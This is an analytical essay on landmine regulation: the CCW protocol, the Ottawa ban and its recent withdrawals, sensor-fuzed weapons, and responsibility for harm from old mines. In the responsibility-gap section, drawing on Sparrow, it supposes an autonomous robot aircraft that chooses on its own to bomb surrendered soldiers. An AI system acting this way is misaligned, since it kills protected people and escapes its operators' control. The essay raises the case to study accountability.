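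An anti-handling device undoes the restriction in another way. It sets off the mine when somebody tries to move or disarm it, which slows down enemy engineers. The mine then has two target profiles, a heavy vehicle and anyone who tampers with it, including civilian deminers and a farmer who tries to drag it out of her field. The device also makes it dangerous to disarm or remove the mine, which is the only way to bring it back under human control. Amended Protocol II forbids anti-handling devices that can keep working after a self-deactivating mine has deactivated. If the mine has no self-deactivation, the device may lawfully last as long as the mine does.

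### Why the talks on anti-vehicle mines failed

In 2001 the United States and Denmark proposed a new CCW protocol on anti-vehicle mines that would combine limits on place and time. Every anti-vehicle mine outside a marked perimeter would have to be detectable with a metal detector, destroy itself after a while and have a battery backup. About 30 states came to support the plan. In November 2005 Russia and China led the opposition to opening formal negotiations, which was enough to block them because the CCW normally works by consensus. According to Boese's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters*, Russia questioned whether these mines endangered civilians, while China thought the changes too difficult and expensive.

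In *Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2006), Russia said that modern fuzes "reliably identify military vehicles as targets", and that in Chechnya the overwhelming majority of military casualties from explosive devices came from anti-personnel mines and home-made bombs. But casualties among soldiers cannot show whether a mine spares civilians. In its 2003 paper, Russia put the probability that a modern fuze classifies its target above 0.95, but did not say how often a fuze mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. If the remaining 5% were mistakes of that kind, a mine would be more likely than not to hit one of the first 14 civilian vehicles to pass. Later casualty counts also cast doubt on the claim that fuzes are reliable. Researchers from SIPRI and the Geneva centre recorded 137 incidents with anti-vehicle mines in the first nine months of 2015, and 54% of the casualties were civilians. This figure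 is rough because the researchers often had trouble establishing what type of mine had exploded.

The argument about cost was better founded. Russia estimated that the new requirements would cost over $200 per mine, which matters to a state that wants thousands of them along its borders. But long-lived mines that are hard to find are also expensive to clear, and donors may pay for that many years later, rather than the army that saved money by buying the cheaper mine. HALO estimated that donors could have saved about $30 million in Somaliland if the mines on its roads had had metal cases. At $200 per mine, that sum would have paid to modernise 150,000 mines.

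Brazil's coordinator tried to rescue the talks in 2006 by loosening the text. Amended Protocol II requires a minefield perimeter to have both monitoring and a barrier, but the new draft required only one of them. It also offered three options for the disputed rules on metal content and active life, which could bind all states, bind only those that opted in, or be advisory. Russia's counter-proposal, *An Integrated Approach to Efforts to Ensure More Effective Protection of Civilians* (2006), made the technical standards advisory and lifted the marking requirement during active hostilities, when guards are most likely to leave.

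The conference ended without a treaty in November 2006, and its *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008) shows that delegates explained the failure differently. Pakistan denied that a few reluctant countries were to blame. It said the proposals ignored the balance between security and humanitarian concerns, and that deminers did not need mines to be detectable or to have timers. India, which also has a long border to defend, was disappointed that negotiations had not even begun. Ireland still thought it essential to keep long-lived mines inside marked perimeters. Just over 20 states promised to follow stricter rules as national policy, which helps people living near those states' mines but does not bind the governments that had objected.

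Moyes thinks that the experts disagreed about almost everything that mattered, including how much harm the mines did, what armies needed them for and whether the proposed rules would help. His main criticism is that even a successful treaty would have accepted the wrong principle underlying the talks, that armies need not keep civilians away completely as long as they weigh the risk against military need. He warns that applying this principle to other weapons would permit machines that move about "striking military and civilian vehicles at random" if somebody had judged the overall deployment proportionate. The general ban on indiscriminate attacks should rule that out, but it already applied to mines and had not kept them off civilian roads.

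Timers fail, as the bomblets in Lebanon showed, and the opponents could fairly say so. But that is a reason to require fences and guards in addition to timers, and the counter-proposal weakened those too. Another round of expert talks in 2012 produced no agreement. In a working paper, the Russian Federation (2024) still had reservations about reopening the subject and dismissed the idea that these mines pose a special humanitarian threat.

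### Mines that listen before they fire

Some mines have much more selective triggers than a pressure plate. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War naval mine, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep seabed. It reportedly detected submarines by their sound, did not respond to surface ships, and released the torpedo when a submarine came within range. Almost every submarine at those depths belongs to a navy, so the sound of a submarine is a far better sign of a military target than weight is on a country road. But the target could still be a neutral country's submarine, or an enemy submarine on its way home after a ceasefire.

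Russia's POM-3, which Ukrainian bomb disposal teams found near Kharkiv in 2022, is designed to detect people, which is harder. Rockets scatter the mine, and a sensor in the ground picks up the vibration of footsteps. When somebody comes close enough, the mine throws an explosive charge into the air, where it bursts. According to some reports, the sensor can tell soldiers from civilians. Footsteps can plausibly show that a person is walking, and perhaps that the person is carrying a heavy load, but farmers carry heavy loads too. As Moyes points out, no inherent characteristic separates soldiers from civilians. Even a sensor that recognised uniforms would have to detect when a soldier was wounded or surrendering, which is one reason the ICRC opposes autonomous weapons that target people.

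The best argument for sensors concerns tanks, because vehicles differ more from one another than people do. Sauer imagines a modern version of the German PARM mine with a camera, a heat sensor, a microphone and the old pressure-sensitive cable. It would fire only at something whose appearance, sound, heat and weight match those of a Russian T-72 tank. Soldiers could also switch it off by radio. He argues that people would have more control over this mine than over the existing one, because they could better predict what it would hit and could stop it. Armies may already lawfully use the existing PARM, so he sees one that hits fewer wrong targets as a plain improvement.

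That is hard to dispute for a mine that stays in place for a week. Whether it also justifies a long active life depends partly on how rare mistakes are. Sauer asks whether one false alarm in a million would be safe enough, or whether the standard should be one in ten million. If 50 civilian vehicles pass such a mine every day for ten years, that is 182,500 passes. The chance that the mine hits at least one vehicle is about 17% at one error in a million, and about 2% at one in ten million. If engineers could prove the second figure, sensor errors would no longer be a strong reason for a short limit. Proving it would take tens of millions of trial passes by varied civilian vehicles. Sauer himself also notes that an enemy could deceive the camera so that the mine fires at a minivan.

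A mine may correctly match a target that it should not attack, such as the army lorry bringing food after the ceasefire. Ukraine also has T-72s, so a tank's shape does not show which side it belongs to. Sauer's radio link would solve this as long as it worked. He leaves open whether the mine should disable itself if the link breaks, but a mine with a long active life needs that feature as much as a drifting sea mine does.

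### The tank and the bus

The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. These are military whatever they are doing at the time, so there is much less risk that one of them will have become a civilian object before the strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates this risk with a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to carry soldiers. The bus is a military objective only while it carries them, but the weapon strikes after the bus has gone back to carrying civilians.

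A better camera would not have saved the people on the bus, because the bus looks and sounds the same and weighs about the same on both days, but different people are using it. A person watching the road might have seen the soldiers leave. A target profile therefore works best when what the sensor measures changes along with the target's legal status. This is usually the case for a tank, but often not for a bus, a bridge or a pickup truck.

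This makes the ICRC's proposal a limit on time as well as on targets. A profile for tanks goes out of date more slowly than a profile for buses, so a user can justify leaving the weapon active for longer, but not indefinitely, because the circumstances around a tank can change. Under Amended Protocol II, an object is a military objective only if destroying it would also bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank being towed to a museum after the war fails that test, though it would still match every sensor in Sauer's mine. A tank parked beside a clinic raises the same question of proportionality as the radar beside a school.

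### Five conditions at once

The governments that banned cluster munitions in 2008 did not rely on any single limit. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) exempts weapons that release submunitions, which are smaller explosive devices, only if they meet all five of its conditions. A weapon that meets four is still illegal, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* explains. The M85 shell from the last section, for example, does not qualify for the exemption.

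| Condition for the exemption | The M85 shell used in Lebanon |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | Each weighs a fraction of a kilogram |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Explodes on whatever it hits |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Has a self-destruction mechanism, but not an electronic one |
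| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | None |

The exemption covers artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS. Each shell releases two submunitions, which scan the ground for a vehicle as they fall and fire at it. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon also seeks out vehicles, but each bomb carries 40 warheads, too many to qualify.

To be acceptable under the convention, such weapons must avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". A traditional attack can scatter hundreds or many thousands of submunitions, according to *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a United Nations guide to the treaty. The limit on number and the single-target rule reduce the area effect, and the two electronic features reduce the risk from submunitions that fail to explode. The exemption probably had a political reason too, since it allowed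 Germany, France and Sweden to join the ban without giving up their shells of this kind.

The limit on number is useful because it works even when the manufacturer's reliability figures are wrong. If one in ten submunitions fails, a shell with 49 leaves about five duds, a shell with nine leaves about one, and five shells with two each leave about one in total. An inspector can also check the number by opening a shell, but can't check the failure rate that way. However, the limit applies to each shell, not to the whole attack, so a battery that fires 50 shells with nine submunitions each could still release 450.

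The exemption gives little support to the idea that good sensors justify a long active life. It was written for weapons that search for only a few seconds and are meant to destroy themselves if they find nothing, so traffic on the road has hardly any time to change after the crew fires. The convention does not apply to mines, which might have to rely on the same sensor through a ceasefire and the return of refugees.

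The five conditions also don't require a submunition to tell a tank from a farm truck, only to detect and engage a "single target object". In 2012 Moyes complained that nobody had made clear to what extent the heat of a civilian vehicle could trigger the SMArt 155, the BONUS or the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. The gunners therefore have to check, just before they fire, that no civilian vehicles are in the target area. With a mine that used the same sensor, somebody would have to repeat that check for as long as the mine stayed live.

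## Did banning the victim's trigger work better than regulating it?

In 1997, most governments stopped trying to regulate anti-personnel mines with better timers, fences and sensors, and banned them instead. The Mine Ban Convention, also called the Ottawa treaty, forbids its parties to use, make, store or trade these mines "under any circumstances", even if they have timers or lie inside a guarded perimeter. If the platoon that mined the track had come from a member state, its mine would have been illegal from the moment it was made.

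### From Geneva to Ottawa

The Convention grew out of disappointment with the 1996 protocol. Because the CCW works by consensus, governments that wanted to keep their mines could hold out until they got rules they could accept, including the nine-year delay for the timers. In October 1996, five months after the protocol's adoption, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 and sign a complete ban. The governments that wanted a ban negotiated it outside the United Nations, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, did not get it, and stayed out. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearbook of the campaign behind the ban, records that the Convention was adopted on 18 September 1997, received 122 signatures that December, and entered into force on 1 March 1999.

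Giving up consensus left the ban without the big military powers that had accepted the protocol, and Egypt and Iran still object that the talks took place outside the UN.

### The Claymore and the tripwire

The Convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to injure or kill. The 1996 protocol's wording was "primarily designed", which let a manufacturer argue that the mine's main target was something else. The new definition depends on who sets off the mine, regardless of the size of its charge or how long it stays active.

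Whether the Convention allows an American Claymore depends on how it is triggered. The Claymore is a curved case, about the size of a large book, with some 700 steel balls packed in front of a sheet of explosive. The Convention allows a soldier to stand it facing the enemy, run a wire back to his position and fire it with a hand-held switch. If he connects the same case to a tripwire across a path, he has laid a banned mine. The 1996 protocol would have let him use the tripwire too, under its 72-hour exception to the fencing rule.

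Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* explains the distinction in terms of control, and cites a member state's description of the permitted version as a weapon whose user "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision as to detonation". Docherty, in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, traces the same idea to the 1907 one-hour rule for sea mines. The soldier with the switch can still kill the wrong person, particularly at night, and is still bound by the duties of distinction and proportionality. But he decides with information from that moment, and if he leaves and takes the switch with him, a farmer who walks past the weapon eleven years later will not set it off.

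Some mines can be set off by either a soldier or the victim. A soldier can fire Russia's MOB or fit it with a pull, tension-release or seismic fuze. ICBL-CMC's yearbook lists it among at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine that Russian forces have used in Ukraine, and treats it as prohibited when it is victim-activated. An inspector who finds MOBs in a depot therefore cannot tell from their casing alone how soldiers will use them.

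### Spider and its override switch

The United States ran into the same difficulty when it looked for a replacement for its own mines. That search produced Spider, a system of units that soldiers place by hand. Each unit holds up to six small grenade launchers pointing in different directions, with thin tripwires. When somebody pulls a wire, the unit sends a radio signal to a soldier at a control station, who decides whether to fire. The last human decision therefore comes seconds before the explosion. The soldier can also switch the units off and collect them.

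Spider's early design also had a "battlefield override", a setting that let the tripwire fire the grenade directly. The military case for it is that an operator under attack may have to leave his post, or may get more alarms than he can answer, and without the override the field would then stop working. Human Rights Watch objected in 2005 that the override turned Spider into an anti-personnel mine. The next year Senators Patrick Leahy and Arlen Specter introduced a bill against buying victim-activated weapons. The Army eventually fielded Spider without the override.

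Under the yearbook's reading of the Convention for the MOB, Spider would have been lawful until someone used the override. Human Rights Watch's reading was stricter, and it fits the word "designed" better, since engineers had built the system to be fired by either an operator or a victim. It also fits the problem of time, because a weapon with the override on stays live after its operator is lost, as the mine on the track did. If the override is off, the grenades remain in the field, but no passer-by can fire them with a tripwire.

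Spider restores a human decision but does not ensure that it is a good one. The signal shows only that something has pulled a wire, so an operator who cannot see the spot does not know whether it was an enemy scout, a child or a goat. If he fires at every alarm, the people on the path are hardly safer than they would be with a tripwire mine. This is the person at the "fire" button whom Article 36 had in mind. A soldier with a Claymore usually avoids the problem because his wire is short and he can see his target.

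### What an accuser has to prove

A ban is easier to police than a set of technical conditions. In July 2025 a mine exploded under a Thai patrol near the Cambodian border, and other mines injured Thai soldiers in the following weeks. Both countries belong to the Convention. Thailand accused Cambodian troops of laying new Soviet-designed PMN-2 mines. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on its own side of the border.

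So the dispute was about who had buried the mines and when. ICBL-CMC reports that a British mine expert judged from pictures that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia suggested that floods and erosion could make old mines look new. The expert replied that floodwater does not clean mines and rebury them neatly. Under the 1996 protocol, Thailand would also have had to address fences, guards, records and timers, any of which could have made a new mine lawful.

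Even the simpler question was not answered quickly. Four days of fighting followed the second explosion. Thailand asked for clarification through the UN Secretary-General on 24 July, and Cambodia replied in October. More than a year later, the campaign's new yearbook, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, still attributed mine use in the border region to unconfirmed actors, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

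### The record since 1999

The 2026 yearbook came out on 24 November. Its main figures appear in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), and in *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a news report from Norway's Teknisk Ukeblad. The figures below on stockpiles and producers come from the 2025 edition, which Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) summarises.

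| Measure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| States bound by the Convention | 162 | Down from 166: five left and Lebanon joined |
| Mines destroyed from stockpiles | Over 55 million | 94 states have finished; Greece and Ukraine are years past their deadlines |
| Listed producers | 12 states, four of them apparently active | Poland and Finland plan to start production |
| Land cleared by member states in 2025 | 388.3 km² | Down 18% |
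| States and areas with known or suspected anti-personnel mines | At least 65 | At least 57 in the 2025 edition |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | At least 6,929 | Up 10% |

The fall in the number of producers is the clearest success, since more than 50 countries once made these mines. The stockpile figure is also large, though *Lebanon Accession to mine ban convention* (2026), from the secretariat of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, puts it a little lower, at over 53 million.

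Figures for cleared land are much less certain. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), about a rival survey by Norwegian People's Aid, gives 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025. That area is less than half of what *Landmine Monitor* reports for 22 member states alone, so the two surveys must define clearance differently, though both show that it fell.

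The larger total for "released" land can also mislead. Member states released 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, but they released 80% of it through non-technical survey, in which teams study records and interview residents to identify suspected land that has no mines. This work is useful because people can farm the land again, but it removes no mines, and much of it would be unnecessary if armies had kept good maps.

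Casualties show no steady decline. These are *Landmine Monitor*'s totals for selected years, as first published or close to it:

| 1999 | 2013 | 2016 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 9,000 | about 3,300 | about 8,600 | 7,073 | 4,710 | 5,757 | 6,279 | 6,929 |

ScheerPost's *Truly barbaric number of people killed or maimed by landmines* (2025) gives a total of 165,724 casualties since 1999. That averages about 6,370 a year over the 26 years to 2024, so 2025 was worse than the average year since the ban took effect. These figures are minimums, because many explosions in remote areas or behind front lines go unreported.

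### How much did the treaty cause?

Casualties had fallen by almost two thirds by 2013. They then more than doubled in three years, although no state had left the Convention. The wars in Afghanistan, Libya, Ukraine and Yemen explain the rise much better than anything that happened to the treaty, and fewer or smaller wars may explain part of the earlier fall that would otherwise be credited to the Convention.

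The latest figures support the same conclusion. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties in 2025 and Syria had 1,602, together half of the world's total, and neither country has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In Myanmar both the army and its opponents lay mines, and the army has done so every year since the first edition of *Landmine Monitor* in 1999. Syria's war had largely ended, but its casualties rose by more than half because people were going home. On first-published figures, Syria accounts for 587 of the 650 additional casualties worldwide. The returning families were in the same position as the farmer, and a ban on new mines could have protected them only if it had come early enough to stop the old ones from being laid.

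The casualty totals are also a poor test of this particular treaty because they include weapons it does not cover. For 2024 they break down as follows:

| Cause | Casualties in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines set off by the victim | 2,077 | 33% |
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 25% |
| Everything else, including anti-vehicle mines, unexploded shells and unidentified devices | 2,662 | 42% |

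Improvised mines fall under the ban if a person can set them off, but most of their makers belong to armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states. These groups used mines in ten member states in 2024 and 2025. This could count against the Convention, or in its favour, since the groups may be building their own mines because they can no longer buy them. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines new casualties show need support treaty ban* (2024) credits the treaty with a "virtual end" to transfers. But a homemade mine can be just as deadly, so ending the trade protects people only if the groups make fewer mines than they would have bought.

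Casualties from factory-made mines, which are closer to what the Convention was meant to prevent, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to their highest level since 2011. Much of the increase came from new mine use by states that have not joined the Convention.

Clearance has surely saved lives, but funding explains a good part of it. Spending on mine action was about $1.1 billion in 2025. In 2024 the five largest donors gave 62% of international funding, and the largest was the United States, which has never joined the Convention. UN News (2025) reported that when the United States froze its funding in 2025, programmes suffered in both member and non-member states. The Convention requires its parties to clear their land by a deadline, which gives donors a plan to pay for. Landmine Monitor (2025) reported that thirty-one parties had finished by late 2025, and Croatia has since declared itself free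 of mines after almost 30 years of work. Without the treaty, some of these countries would have cleared their land anyway, though probably more slowly.

The destroyed stockpiles are the best evidence that the ban itself changed something. Neither peace nor the 1996 protocol would have required 94 governments to destroy their mines, since the protocol lets armies keep any mine that meets its standards. Some of the 55 million mines destroyed were old and would have been scrapped anyway, and many would never have left their depots, but destroying them ensured that no future government could lay them.

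Another reason for caution is that governments chose whether to join the ban, and those with no use for mines gave up the least by joining. The best test of the ban is how members behave when they do have a use for mines.

### The case for mines on a long border

Finland has 5.6 million people and a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia. A minefield seldom stops an army permanently, but it holds attackers in place while artillery fires at them, and it works where the defender has no soldiers to spare. Anti-personnel mines also protect anti-vehicle mines, which enemy engineers could otherwise walk up to and remove by hand. *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (The Star, 2025) reports that military analysts thought leaving the ban could help Ukraine slow Russian advances.

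Several of the armies concerned had recently questioned the need for anti-personnel mines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, opposed leaving the Convention. He said that mines add only a little to other barriers, do not work against mechanised infantry, and need watching day and night, which takes many soldiers in peacetime. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that the country could defend itself without leaving. Finland's defence forces had written in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines critical.

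The fighting in Ukraine weakens one of Kalniņš's points. When the Biden administration sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in November 2024, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that soldiers on foot were now leading Russian attacks, with vehicles behind them. Anti-personnel mines are useful against that kind of attack. Kalniņš's point about the guards still holds as long as the army intends to keep its minefields under watch.

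Raymond Johansen, the head of Norwegian People's Aid, told the news agency NTB that these mines have very limited value in modern war and hit almost only civilians. Civilians made up 84% of the victims in 2025 whose status was known. That figure does not establish that the mines have little military value, because armies often hide their own losses and a minefield can turn back an enemy battalion without causing any casualties.

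The governments that left the treaty did not claim to need mines immediately. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland wrote that the threat had grown and that they wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said in April that the country faced no immediate military threat. His government did not publish its review of the question, so outsiders cannot see what had changed since 2022.

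### Five withdrawals and an attempted suspension

A state can leave the Convention on six months' notice. The first five withdrawals in its history took effect on these dates:

| State | No longer bound from | Gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | 10 July 2025 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | 20 August 2025 |

All five had voted for the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty until shortly before they moved to leave. In October 2024 Finland and the other Nordic countries urged every state to join without delay, and within six months Finland was preparing to leave. Such votes are weak evidence of what a government will do when it feels threatened.

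Teknisk Ukeblad reports that, according to Norwegian People's Aid, Poland now intends to buy nearly 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and Finland plans to make one million from 2028. The total is more than a quarter of the number of mines that 94 states destroyed in about 25 years. Most of the new mines may never leave storage, but if armies laid them all, deminers working at the worldwide pace of 2025 would need about 140 years to remove them.

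Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the Convention a state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. President Zelensky announced a withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but on 18 July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. By then there were growing signs that its forces were already using anti-personnel mines, although the scale is unknown.

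Ukraine's legal argument rests on article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. When Ukraine accepted the mine ban, it relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. On this view, Russia's invasion removed the basis for Ukraine's consent.

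ICBL-CMC rejects this because the ban applies "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations, and because a treaty about weapons foresees war, so a war cannot count as an unforeseen change. It also argues that article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during armed conflict. That slightly overstates article 73, which only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. The mine ban's exit clause is a better objection, because it specifically covers a member that wants to leave during a war and requires it to wait. If such a state could suspend the treaty instead, the clause would have no effect.

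Ukraine is still in a hard position. It gave up antipersonnel mines but Russia never did, and the ban binds Ukraine during the war, the only time when going without them is a serious disadvantage. The people who will farm the land afterwards are better off if no mines are laid, because a mine is just as dangerous to them if the side that laid it had a just cause.

### American policy since 1992

The United States has never been bound by the ban, so each president has been able to set his own limits.

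| Year | Policy |
|---|---|
| 1992 | A moratorium on exports of anti-personnel mines begins |
| 1998 | Clinton aims to join the Convention by 2006 if the Pentagon finds alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush drops that aim; he gives up mines without timers by 2010 but keeps those with timers for use anywhere |
| 2014 | Obama ends production and limits use to the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump again lets commanders use mines with timers anywhere |
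| 2022 | Biden restores the limit to Korea and promises not to transfer mines |
| 2024 | Biden sends anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the 2022 policy rescinded, according to press reports in December |

Biden's 2024 decision, which he announced on 20 November, contradicted his own policy of two years earlier. On the same day, Human Rights Watch praised the virtual end to mine transfers. American officials stressed that the mines' batteries would run down within weeks, the same argument made for the 1996 timers.

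Despite these reversals, American forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. Campaigners attribute this to the stigma the Convention created, even among states outside it. That is plausible, but the United States has also had little need for the mines, because since then it has fought mostly far from home, with control of the air and no border of its own to hold. American practice is therefore weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than Finland's is.

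A single order reversed the 2022 US policy, whereas the five European governments needed parliamentary votes and six months' notice to leave the ban, and the ban still applied during the notice period. FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, saw the weakness of presidential policy early. Its *Issue brief US policy landmines* (2021) asked Congress for a law against making, using or transferring these mines, with no exception for any region, but Congress has not passed one.

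### A rule without exceptions under threat of invasion

Of the six European NATO members that share a land border with Russia, five left the Convention and only Norway stayed. No country elsewhere has followed them so far, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) records that Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, during its own conflict. Lebanon is an encouraging but easier case, because it has never made or exported these mines and has old minefields to clear. The ban has held almost everywhere except where a government expected it might soon have to fight a stronger neighbour on its own soil.

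The exit clause may have led the five to leave sooner. It is meant to keep members from dropping the ban when war breaks out, and Ukraine shows that a state that waits until then remains bound. A government that thinks it might want mines in a future war therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. The clause is a good protection against panic in wartime, but it also gives states a reason to leave early, just in case they are attacked.

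An exception for self-defence might have kept Finland and Poland in the treaty. It would also have covered nearly every minefield in the world, since almost every army describes its mines as defensive, and Thailand and Cambodia would now be arguing about which of them was acting in self-defence. It would also have been hard to persuade countries to destroy 55 million mines that they might lawfully need later. They destroyed them under a ban that made no allowance for any country's particular need, but for the same reason a country whose need became serious could only withdraw.

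Regulation did no better than the ban at restraining the states that mattered most. The 1996 protocol binds Russia, yet ICBL-CMC calls Russia's use of mines in Ukraine the most widespread in decades. The protocol does still bind the five countries that left the ban, so its rules on timers and guarded perimeters apply to their mines. Guarding a perimeter is the round-the-clock work that Kalniņš said would take so many soldiers. But the protocol excuses an army from that work if an enemy attack has driven it off, and the new mines are meant to be used against such an attack.

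## Who answers for harm done years later?

When an attack drives an army off its minefield, the mines stay behind, and somebody still has to answer for the harm they cause. Several parties could be responsible for the mine that injured the farmer. A soldier buried it, a commander picked the track and a factory made the fuze. The army posted the platoon elsewhere and lost the map, and the government that ran the district after the war never searched the track. Each can blame another, and some of the people involved may be dead. Philosophers have mostly asked who deserves blame. Judges and diplomats have made more progress by asking who should have warned the farmer, who has to clear the track and who pays for her treatment.

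### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when somebody should answer for a harm but nobody can fairly be made to. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the ordinary rule for machines. As long as a machine works as its maker specified, the operator answers for what it does, because she accepted that responsibility when she switched it on. If it does something else, the maker answers. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule is fair because the operator knows from the instructions, written or not, what to expect, and this gives her control.

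Machines that learn while they work disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody told the lift to do this, and the maker can argue that the system had changed its own settings since delivery and that mistakes are unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error.

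A pressure mine does not learn, and its plate worked as the maker had specified when the farmer stepped on it. Under Matthias's rule, whoever put the mine into operation therefore accepted responsibility for the result. If a mine has a timer and the timer fails, some responsibility seems to shift to the maker, but an army that scatters thousands of these mines knowing that some timers fail has accepted responsibility for those failures too. American soldiers could read about such failures in their field manual.

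Still, the rule fits a candle better than a mine, because a candle burns for an evening in a room its owner knows, and little changes between the lighting and the fire. Matthias himself requires a responsible person to know the particular facts surrounding his action. The soldier knew those facts when he pulled the pin, but he knew nothing about conditions on the track eleven years later.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues from the responsibility gap that autonomous weapons should not be used at all. He describes a robot aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen. They also could not predict what the machine would learn, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The case for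 blaming the commander is stronger, since an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land off target. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, he would be punished for choices he did not control. The aircraft itself cannot suffer in any way that would count as punishment.

Sparrow concludes that nobody can answer for the deaths, and that using such a weapon is therefore wrong. He argues that a just war requires that somebody can answer for each person killed, because we owe our enemies at least that much respect and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

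He thinks anti-personnel mines break the same requirement. When an army uses them, he writes, "no one is taking responsibility for the decision" about who dies. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a thing with little or no autonomy is only a cause, and that the person who put it there is responsible. Hardly any weapon has less autonomy than a pressure plate, so the commander should be responsible for the farmer's injury, and there should be no gap in responsibility.

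Both claims can be true if they are about different decisions. The commander decided to mine the track and can answer for that, but nobody decided to hurt the farmer, so nobody can give her family a reason why it was her. The same is true of a stray shell, which Sparrow accepts as the kind of accident that happens in war. He objects to a weapon only if it is *typically* impossible to find the people responsible. Old mines often meet that description, but mainly because armies kept no records or lost them. A log of who laid what and where would solve much of this problem, but it would not help with the robot aircraft.

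### Can blame reach back eleven years?

Suppose the log exists and the soldier is alive. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) begins with two excuses that almost everyone accepts. One is that the person couldn't help it, and the other is that the person didn't know and nobody could have expected them to. The soldier has both excuses on the day of the explosion.

The tracing condition for meaningful human control draws on the example of a drunk driver. He has the first excuse too, but we blame him anyway. His responsibility for the crash is derivative, meaning it rests on his earlier choice to drink. We can blame drivers on this basis because everyone knows how alcohol affects them.

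Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that many other cases fail at this point. One of his examples is Jeff, who at fifteen notices that rude boys do better with girls and trains himself to be a jerk. Decades later, his company tells him to lay off some long-serving employees, and he does it with great cruelty. Vargas supposes that by then Jeff cannot help being like this, and that at fifteen he could not have foreseen this outcome. Yet most of us blame him. Vargas says we can give up tracing, change our account of what the person must have known, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think. The last option would favour the soldier, because he could not have foreseen harming this farmer, just as Jeff could not have foreseen harming those employees.

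Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether Jeff could foresee the outcome depends on how we describe it. At fifteen, he could not know that he would dismiss certain people on a certain day, but he could know that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat somebody badly. They think this is enough to make him responsible. Similarly, a man who gets drunk and then hits a pedestrian with his car can be responsible without having known which pedestrian he would hit.

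To be responsible for an injury years later, the mine-layer needed to foresee that a civilian could step on the mine after the fighting had moved on. Foreseeing only that the mine would hurt somebody, as it was meant to, is not enough, because injuring an enemy infantryman that week would have been lawful. But he did not need to foresee that it would injure a particular farmer eleven years later, since nobody could have foreseen that.

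Whether the soldier could foresee the harm depends on what he knew about his own army. The track ran between two fields, people would want the fields back, and the mine had no timer to disarm it. If his army usually left its mines behind, he could foresee what might happen. If it always lifted them within the week, he had good reason to expect it to do so again, and most of the blame belongs to whoever later chose to leave this one live. The delay itself excuses nobody, because the soldier's choice was just as careless whether the mine goes off after one year or eleven.

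Whether a mine hurts anyone depends partly on luck. Two soldiers may lay identical mines on neighbouring tracks with equal indifference, and a deminer finds one mine while the other injures a farmer. It seems odd to call the soldier who laid the second mine a worse man. This is a reason to base punishment on the soldier's choice and compensation on the victim's injury, as many legal systems partly do.

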